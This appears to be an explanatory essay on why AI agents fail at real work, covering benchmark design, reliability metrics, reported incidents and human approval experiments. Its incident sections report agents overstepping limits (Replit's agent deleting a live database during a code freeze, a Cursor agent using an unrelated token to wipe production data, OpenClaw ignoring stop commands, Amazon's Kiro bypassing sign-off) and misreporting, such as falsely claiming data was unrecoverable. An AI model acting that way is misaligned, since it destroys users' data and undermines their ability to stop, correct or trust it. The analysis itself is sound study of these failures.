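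The design task is closer to a hard-to-define requirement. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart with too much information, while one of Epoch's designers produced a clean one. The examples showed the house style, although nobody had written it down as rules. The designer presumably had experience with the style that the model lacked, so the comparison is less fair than the one in GauntletBench. In both rounds, the models did worst where the work called for judgement. In November, Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

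A score of zero tasks passed can hide progress. Epoch had removed a basic charting task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If testers remove each task once models can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The number of tasks removed is a better measure of progress. In February 2026, when Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job, the models failed every task he gave them.

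Agents' scores on other measures of paid work are also rising fast from a low base. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges decide whether an agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Fable 5, though part of the improvement came from better software around the model.

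### When the test itself is missing a requirement

So far, the failures seem to come mostly from poor skill and judgement. The clearest cases of missing requirements come from faulty benchmark tasks, which make agents look worse than they are.

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) analyzes tasks that people proposed for a benchmark of command-line work. They included 125 that no agent had honestly passed. Reviewers had rejected many of these, some because the instructions were ambiguous and others because the grading program was faulty or the task was a duplicate. A benchmark designer who chose tasks only because their pass rate was zero would therefore include many that nobody could pass.

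Another example is τ-bench, a 2024 test in which an agent handles customer-service requests, such as changing a flight booking, by talking with a simulated customer and editing a database. When other researchers checked its 50 airline tasks, they found errors in 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. In October, Epoch reviewed four other benchmarks and rated three as flawed.

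Good benchmark designers remove or repair tasks with missing requirements, so scores on good benchmarks can't show how often missing requirements cause failures in real work. To measure the effect, a tester would have to give agents the same jobs twice, once with a complete description and once with the sort of incomplete message a busy colleague sends, and compare the results. None of the benchmarks described here does this, so the size of the effect is still unknown.

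### What an average conceals

An agent can also fail at work because it doesn't do the same thing every time. Most benchmarks run each task once and report the success rate, so they can't measure this inconsistency.

Two measures make the difference visible. Suppose an agent attempts the same task k times, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p.

- pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds: 1 − (1 − p)^k.
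- pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed: p^k.

An agent's pass^k on a benchmark is the average of its pass^k on each task. Yao and colleagues introduced the measure with τ-bench, which includes airline customer service tasks. Many customers ask an airline for the same thing, and the airline wants them all to get the right answer.

Two agents can both succeed on 80% of their attempts but fail in different patterns. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. A steady agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

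| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |

An agent that averages 80% can have a pass^5 anywhere from 33% to 80%, and you can't determine where from the average alone.

Which agent is better depends on whether somebody can easily check the results. A programmer with good automatic tests might well prefer the erratic agent, let it try five times and keep a version that works. A bank could not do that with transfers. For work that nobody checks, the steady agent is far more useful, because once people learn which fifth of the tasks it can't do, they can give those to someone else. It is also easier to test, because one run of each task shows whether it can do that task. The erratic agent still has a one-in-five chance of failing next time on a task it has just passed.

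### Measuring reliability

Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent behaves, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure it. The paper draws on aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where good average performance has never been enough, and splits reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics in total.

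| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs have the same outcome? Do they use similar kinds of action? Do the actions come in a similar order? Do the runs cost about the same? |
| Robustness | How much of its success rate does the agent keep when tools fail? When data formats and tool interfaces change? When somebody rewords the instructions? |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its success rate (calibration)? Is it more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (discrimination)? How far off are its confidence ratings overall (the Brier score)? |
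| Safety | How often does the agent stay within its rules? How severe are the breaches? |

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after the check for errors, and on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, both from early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

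Each agent did each task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, so any remaining differences came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. They then ran the tasks with five versions of the instructions reworded by GPT-4o, and with changes to data formats and tool names. In a separate test, they made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, for instance by returning an error or refusing a login. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence, and another language model checked the record of the run for rule violations.

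Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose a great deal and overall reliability rose only a little. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. But the parts of reliability moved very differently:

- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models.
- Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
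- Breaches of the rules became much less common. The usual breach was a wrong charge or refund, and most were of low or moderate severity.
- Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats.
- Rewording still caused trouble, and how much varied widely between models, though the newest did somewhat better.
- Outcomes remained inconsistent. Agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but put them in different orders.

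An agent can recover from a failed login yet fail when a customer asks to "end my plan" rather than "cancel my subscription". One likely reason is that a broken tool returns an error message, from which the agent can learn that it must do something else, while misreading a reworded request produces no such message.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Two of the three measures of robustness were already close to their maximum, so they could not have raised the overall score much. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the faults and format changes that agents meet, so a harsher test might have shown either more progress or less.

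The measure of consistent outcomes has a subtler problem. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency p, it is

(2p − 1)²

This gives 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent above would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. (The value measured from five runs tends to be somewhat higher.) If a better model replaces an old one and p rises from 0 to 0.5 on some task, the new model is more useful, but consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. If p later rises to 1, consistency returns to 1. Models that are halfway through learning a set of tasks could therefore show flat or falling consistency even as they improve.

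This could help explain another finding, that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Both explanations could be true. If the formula fully explained the finding, we might expect tasks of medium difficulty to be the least consistent, but GAIA's three difficulty levels did not show that pattern. Looking at pass^k alongside consistency gives a better sense of whether agents have become dependable, because an agent can't raise pass^k by failing every time.

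### Why safety stays out of the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging would hide the thing it is meant to reveal. Suppose an agent behaves safely on 99% of its tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1%. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a breach) × (average severity of a breach)

where a severe breach counts as 1, a moderate one as 0.5 and a minor one as 0.25. This agent scores 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower it by a quarter of one percentage point. An agent could make that up by being slightly more regular in what it costs to run. The researchers recommend treating any worsening in safety as a barrier to release, whatever the other numbers are.

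The safety score can also hide severe breaches. An agent with one severe breach in a hundred tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with minor breaches on 4% of its tasks (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), because the scale treats a severe breach as only four times as bad as a minor one. The count of severe breaches is a better measure of tail risk. But an agent has only 130 ordinary runs on τ-bench (26 tasks, five runs each), so a count of zero would not rule out a rate of one in a hundred.

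### Do errors compound?

Many people extend the earlier arithmetic of multi-step work to argue that agents are bound to fail at long jobs. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent would complete only about 37% of its 100-step jobs (0.99^100).

Longer tasks are harder for agents. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that failures rise more than proportionally with task length, and that doing well on the parts of a task doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) is a set of command-line tasks that took agents an average of 239 rounds of action and 89 minutes. The best of 17 models, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of them, and the average model passed 6.4%.

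Fitting the formula to those averages gives a success rate of 98.9% for each round, but this figure does not reflect how the agents failed. They often ran out of time after making partial progress, which has more to do with speed or planning than with a single fatal error. Others stopped early because they believed they had finished, without having checked their work properly.

The formula's main weakness is that it ignores self-correction. Suppose the agent still makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but repairs a certain share of the mistakes before they do damage. Its chance of completing the job changes enormously:

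| Share of mistakes repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes can take on jobs ten times as long as one that repairs none, with the same chance of success. For long jobs, finding its own mistakes can matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

The formula also assumes that mistakes fall at random. With a 1% error rate, 100 jobs of 100 steps each contain about 100 mistakes, and if these fall at random, about 37 jobs will have none. But mistakes often come in clusters, because an agent that misunderstands the request at the start will get many later steps wrong. If the same 100 mistakes fall in only ten jobs, the other 90 will have none. Accuracy per step is therefore a poor predictor, on its own, of how many jobs will succeed.

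The strategy game Slay the Spire is a counterexample. Winning takes a long series of decisions, and an early mistake weakens the player for the rest of the run. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% at that difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. The number of decisions presumably doesn't differ much between the two settings, but a player can make fewer mistakes at the hardest one and still win. Real jobs also vary in how many mistakes an agent can make and still succeed. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't get it back, even if it notices the mistake.

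Self-correction also requires an agent to recognise good work. Agents do find and fix many errors, or they could not get through jobs of several hundred steps. But in Epoch's November test, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that bias may check a flawed answer carefully and still approve it.

### Would more capable agents make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues mention the objection that enough capability would make a separate measure of reliability unnecessary. The objection has some merit, because an agent that succeeded at every task under all conditions would be consistent and robust by definition. A higher average success rate also leaves less room for inconsistency. At an average of 80%, pass^5 can lie anywhere from 33% to 80%, but at 99% it must lie between 95% and 99%.

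However, the range of possible values widens again when many people use the agent. If a thousand customers make each request, the relevant figure is pass^1000. For an agent that averages 99%, this can be as high as 99%, if one request in a hundred always fails and the rest never do, or as low as 0.004%, if every request has a 1% chance of failing. In the first case, the company can find the bad requests and send them to its staff. In the second, almost every kind of request will fail for some customers, so the company can't solve the problem by picking out certain requests for staff to handle.

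Readers also cannot tell from an average what the remaining failures are like. Two agents may each complete 99.9% of their tasks, but when they fail, one reports that it could not finish, while the other charges the wrong card and reports success. Better capabilities could make the second kind of failure rarer, and recent models break rules less often, which is a hopeful sign. But calibration and safety have improved much more than consistency and discrimination over the same two years. Rabanser and colleagues interpret this as a sign that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety. If so, those gains did not come from better capabilities alone, and consistency and discrimination may also need deliberate work.

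The newest models in the study already have successors, and some may be much more consistent. A 98% win rate over repeated games measures consistency as well as skill, at least in one setting where the rules never change. Running the same five-run protocol on GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 would show whether they have closed the gap on ordinary tasks.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on its autonomy, meaning how much it does before a human is next involved. Coding assistants became popular while they were still quite unreliable because programmers looked at each suggestion before using it. An agent that gets nine out of ten tasks right can be a good assistant when someone reviews its work. If the same agent issues refunds overnight, its mistakes reach customers before anyone has seen them.

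## What goes wrong between people and agents?

An agent's autonomy affects both how reliable it needs to be and what people can do once something has gone wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines this using 695 publicly reported incidents in which something broke down between an agent and the people who used or encountered it.

### How 3,754 records became 695 incidents

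Wang and colleagues searched every record in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505), for incidents involving agents. They searched for 98 product names, the collections' own "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They read the news reports behind each one and dropped 255. Of these, 135 involved no deployed agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the harm arose elsewhere, such as in a dispute over training data.

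The search missed some incidents. The team checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had not selected and found that 23 (8.2%) belonged in the study. If the sample was typical, the search missed about 228 incidents, and the study includes only about three quarters of those it was looking for. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the missed incidents are a bigger problem for the counts than for the categories.

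The researchers coded an incident as low autonomy if a person took part each time the system contributed, and as high autonomy if the agent led the work and the person only delegated it, approved proposals or looked at results. They counted 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones. The low-autonomy group includes many chatbots and voice assistants that answer one request at a time, which are barely agents but provide a baseline.

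Two of the researchers described what went wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, then grouped similar descriptions and revised the groups over more than 16 rounds. They ended with 12 failure modes in three stages. The first stage is the interaction, while a person can still shape the result. The second begins once an error has occurred, and the third covers changes over weeks or months of use. An incident can involve several modes. The percentages below are the published counts divided by the number of incidents at each level of autonomy.

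| Failure mode | Incidents | Share of low-autonomy incidents | Share of high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | | |
| People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 14% | 10% |
| People can't tell where information came from or who checked it | 224 | 41% | 17% |
| People can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 4% | 8% |
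| People can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 10% | 15% |
| The agent goes beyond what the person meant to delegate | 261 | 38% | 38% |
| **When something is wrong** | | | |
| Nobody notices the error before it has effects | 152 | 25% | 16% |
| The error is visible, but there is no time to act | 60 | 1% | 22% |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 6% | 7% |
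| Nobody can undo or properly repair the damage | 42 | 5% | 8% |
| **Over time** | | | |
| The agent's behaviour drifts from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 9% | 5% |
| Permission given for one purpose extends to others | 44 | 4% | 12% |
| People come to depend on the agent in unhealthy ways | 54 | 11% | 2% |

The most common failure is the agent going beyond what the person meant to delegate, which makes up the same share of incidents at both levels of autonomy. The failure that differs most between the levels is having no time to act, with 54 of its 60 incidents at high autonomy.

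These figures come from incidents that journalists reported and volunteers collected, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Nobody knows how many times people used these systems without trouble, and failures that a company caught internally rarely appear. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, so any difference between them and the rest partly reflects differences between older and newer products. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of the differences.

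They put more weight on the finding that all 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, and conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than whether one happens. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because broad categories will usually have at least a few cases in each group, and the team derived these from a collection in which two thirds of the incidents had low autonomy. One of the six low-autonomy cases with no time to act was a phone notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final, which has little in common with a deleted database except that nobody could step in. We also can't tell whether less autonomy would mean fewer failures without knowing how much people used each kind of system.

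### What a person can see, stop and undo

The comparison of forms is more convincing. A student asked an image tool to make her photo look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Both systems went beyond the request, but the student could reject the picture, while the journalist had already paid.

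The difference is the systems' autonomy. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 10 of a 50-step job. If someone checks every step, only one step has to be redone. Someone who checks only at the end sees less of what happened and has lost the chance to stop it. They also have more to undo, because the 40 later steps may have built on the mistake, and some of them may have sent a message or deleted a file.

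The same model can fail differently at the same task in two set-ups, because the people who set up an agent choose how often someone checks what it is doing. If Operator had only been able to report prices, the journalist would have received a list. A benchmark that scores only the model can't reveal these differences. Three well-documented cases show how people can fail to see, stop or undo what an agent does.

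### Replit's database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to live systems (Fortune, 2025). According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. On the ninth day of the project, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database. It held records of 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

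Lemkin believed he had delegated nothing to the agent during the freeze. He also assumed that the agent was experimenting on a separate copy of the data, but the app used one database for both development and live use. The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, because Replit offered no way to enforce one. When some of the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands, and no safeguard kept them from affecting the live records.

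Lemkin learned of the deletion only afterwards, so he had no chance to stop it. He could still undo it, but the agent told him that it had destroyed every earlier version and that he couldn't restore the data. He seems to have believed this, although The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. The data was recovered, but the false answer could easily have made the loss permanent. Lemkin was vulnerable to that answer because he relied on the same agent for the work and for information about the damage.

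Replit responded within days by separating development databases from live ones and giving the agent access to the company's recovery documentation. It also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking changes. SaaStr welcomed these changes but noted that they still didn't provide an enforceable freeze.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 he was using Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The steps, in his account, were these:

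1. The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. It looked for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
3. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deletion.
4. The agent sent one command. Railway asked for no confirmation and deleted the live database along with the backups stored in the same volume. This took nine seconds.

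Crane thought the job he had delegated couldn't touch live data and the token could only change web addresses. He was wrong about both, and says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Nobody watching the screen could have read the command, understood it and stopped it in nine seconds. Realistically, he could have prevented the deletion only before the task began, when he didn't know about the risk.

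The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Many of the people affected had never heard of Cursor. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records and emails.

Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway couldn't yet say whether it could recover the data, though it later recovered it. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps separate disaster backups, and the deletion had only made the ordinary ones look unavailable. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that Railway's tokens can't be restricted, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick, and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work required.

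According to Railway, a person who deleted the same volume in the dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent used the interface meant for programs, where the deletion took effect at once. Railway had put the delay only where it expected people to make mistakes, and has since extended it to both routes.

### The inbox that would not stop

Summer Yue's trouble with OpenClaw, described at the start, was different because she could see what was happening and had time to act. She believed she had authorized the agent only to make suggestions. The screenshots that Willison reposted show that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 told it to stop. It continued issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Wang and colleagues report a loss of more than 200 emails.

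Yue's messages went through the same channel as her original instruction, so they could work only if the model processed and acted on them. The screenshots don't show why it didn't. Ending the program's processes on the computer itself finally worked, which didn't depend on the model's response. With a stop button on her phone that did the same thing, she would have had three minutes of useful warning.

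IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards admitted breaking Yue's rule and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Such a promise does very little by itself to prevent a repeat, because it is more text in the session, and Yue's first instruction was lost when the software condensed the session's text.

### Why good performance makes supervision harder

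Engineers met these problems long before language models. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", about people who supervise automated systems such as industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to handle whatever the machine can't. Those rare situations demand the most skill, but an operator who no longer does the routine work gets less practice and has a weaker grasp of what the system is doing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) summarises later research that also found that reliable automation encourages people to monitor it less and leaves them less able to step in.

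Suppose a person reviews 100 of an agent's actions a day. If 10% are wrong, the reviewer finds errors all day and has good reason to keep looking. If the agent improves until only 0.1% are wrong, there is about one error every ten days, and nearly every check finds nothing. Suppose the reviewer then catches only 30% of errors, down from 90%. In 1,000 actions, the old agent made 100 errors, and ten got past the reviewer. The new agent makes one error, which has a 70% chance of getting past. The better agent is still much safer, so the reviewer's decline is no reason to keep the worse one. But the reviewer now contributes almost nothing, and a company that relies on review to catch the rare remaining errors will miss most of them.

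The incidents Wang and colleagues collected include an extreme example. A Tesla driver who had used the Autopilot system for months, and had posted videos praising it, died in 2016 when his car went under a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. His inattention is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument, though a single case can't establish that months of good performance caused it.

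A related idea is mode error, in which a person acts as if a system were in one mode when it is in another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods described it in 1995 in research on how people supervise automation, much of it in airline cockpits. Cockpits at least display the current mode. Lemkin acted as if Replit's agent were in a frozen mode that didn't exist. Yue's agent effectively switched from suggesting deletions to making them when it lost her instruction, and she found out from the deletions.

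Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts worse failures where companies let agents repair company computer systems. He expects the agents to fix most faults, until they meet one that is too hard for them and their repairs make it worse. Engineers would then join late and have to solve a problem the agents could not, in a system the agents have changed and may still be changing.

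People who work with agents may also lose skills. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of agents going wrong at work. About a fifth concerned workers losing skills or the ability to oversee agents. Workers who read a sample of the scenarios found them plausible. But the proportion reflects what a model tends to write, so it is weak evidence of how often workers lose skills.

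### Would approving every step help?

One remedy is to make the agent ask before each action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should supervise agents while they run, because testers can't list every sequence of actions in advance and people who check only the final output miss errors. Whether approval works depends on how well people judge the requests, which several recent experiments have measured.

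Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action, and they approved 40% of the excessive ones (96 of 238).

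That figure is a little unfair to them. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as excessive, though many people would welcome it. Excluding the phone call, the approval rate was 32%. Even so, about a third of them let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

Yan also tested two ways of asking people less often. In one, with 44 people, an AI model chose which actions needed a human decision. It approved eight and referred ten, including all seven excessive ones. People blocked 54% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the first group, so nearly halving the number of requests didn't make them noticeably more careful.

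Another 35 people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40% of excessive actions, although they felt as much in control as the other participants. Yan can't say why they approved so many. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision, often to a moment when the person is inclined to say yes, so it is less cautious than it sounds.

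One problem is that an agent's request for approval shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals and nothing else. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the filename is unremarkable, but the file contains the raw invoices. To see a reason to refuse, the user would need to know how the agent made the file.

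Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original rule and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
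| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers clearly made better decisions when they had more information. The advantage of the last display over the full log is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference ran from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four more. The unsafe requests came from agents that an attacker had manipulated, so the rates may not apply exactly to accidents. But a reviewer would face much the same problem if an agent had put the wrong rows in a file by mistake.

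Checking finished work is no easier. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly broken in two, and silently defective in two, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only the basics. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 18 of 35 in the second. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

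Feedback or practice may explain the improvement. The seven advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners caught 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent nearly 11 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and under six on those where they didn't.

Vigilance may not last long either. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller, but a drop would fit the team's earlier interviews, in which participants described relaxing once an agent seemed to be doing well.

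Problems were so common in all three experiments that human reviewers probably seemed better at catching them than they would be in real use. Between a third and a half of the actions or tasks contained a hidden or unwanted problem, whereas in real use a harmful action might be one in thousands. But people may take more care with their own money and files than with a simulation. An experiment with rare errors, real stakes and weeks of use would help show which effect is larger.

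Evidence from ordinary use suggests that many people stop reading permission requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 agent users said they read them carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the 105, the request showed the command but not its effect on the files.

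Laziness doesn't fully explain this, because careful approval takes time. With the best display, people needed 33 seconds per request, so 300 requests would take two and three quarter hours. Human attention is in short supply, as it was when a queue formed for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines rather than trust, so a tool that learns from those approvals to ask less often could learn the wrong thing.

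### Approval, enforcement and undo

Requiring approval might not have prevented all three deletions. Lemkin would surely have refused a request to delete anything during a freeze. Crane's case is less clear. The agent's command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and a person who thought the task couldn't reach live data might well have approved it. Yue had already required approval for everything, but her rule failed because it was an instruction to the model and no separate software enforced it.

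An approval rule therefore needs enforcement outside the model, and even that can fail if the agent has too much authority. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which was supposed to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. According to Wang and colleagues, this let it bypass the usual two-person sign-off. Kiro then deleted and rebuilt part of a system, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

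The timing and level of detail of a request also matter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the details of one command, and that an agent that asks after doing something irreversible is only notifying its user. A reasonable compromise would be to require approval only for the few actions that nobody can reverse, explain their consequences plainly, and make as many other actions as possible reversible. A 48-hour delay on deletion would have given Crane time to recover the database himself, however little attention he was paying on the Friday afternoon.

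Agents can't undo some actions, particularly ones that affect someone outside the conversation. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent testing what it could do in a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to reverse this, the agent reported that it couldn't give the person their place back.

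## What goes wrong between agents that each work well alone?

The cases so far had an agent on only one side. When agents deal with one another, things can go wrong even if each does exactly what its owner wanted.

Two simple pricing programs gave a clear example long before anyone built agents from language models. In early 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab went to Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he kept returning to the page until he had worked out what the sellers' programs were doing:

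- Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook.
- A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

Multiplying the factors gives 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. A price growing by 26.8% a day takes about 51 days to rise from $134.97 to the peak.

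Both rules make business sense. Eisen assumes profnath wanted the lowest price by a small margin. He suspects bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy a copy if an order came in. If so, it needed to charge well above profnath's price and rely on its better customer ratings to attract buyers.

Either seller could have tested its program alone without finding a problem. Against a rival that always charges $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets $127.06, and both prices then stop changing. Two sellers using profnath's rule would push the price down by about a third of a percent per round. Prices keep rising only when the two rules' factors multiply to more than 1. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise.

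### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures between agents by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether we want them to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | The agents choose actions that don't fit together |
| Conflict | Different but partly compatible | They miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none |
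| Collusion | Competing, as in a market | They cooperate when they should compete |

To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the US convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of moving left. Each model had learned a rule suited to its own country, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

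Hammond and colleagues cite evidence of collusion among pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which adapted to keep prices high. Language-model agents seem to need more prompting to collude. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 simulated runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations. No model in their simulated markets colluded unprompted. When the instructions suggested collusion, some models colluded nearly every time and others consistently refused.

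A feedback loop explains the booksellers' rising prices better than their motives do. Prices might also rise under collusion, but neither seller could hope to sell a book for $20 million. Failures between agents are often better explained by mechanism than by motive, and the same mechanism can cause trouble among both teammates and rivals.

### Misread handoffs

When one agent passes work to another, the second agent gets only the information in the message. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a supervising agent supplied the wrong kind of username for a phone login. The agent doing the login had the documentation but didn't tell the supervisor what the username had to be, and the supervisor didn't ask.

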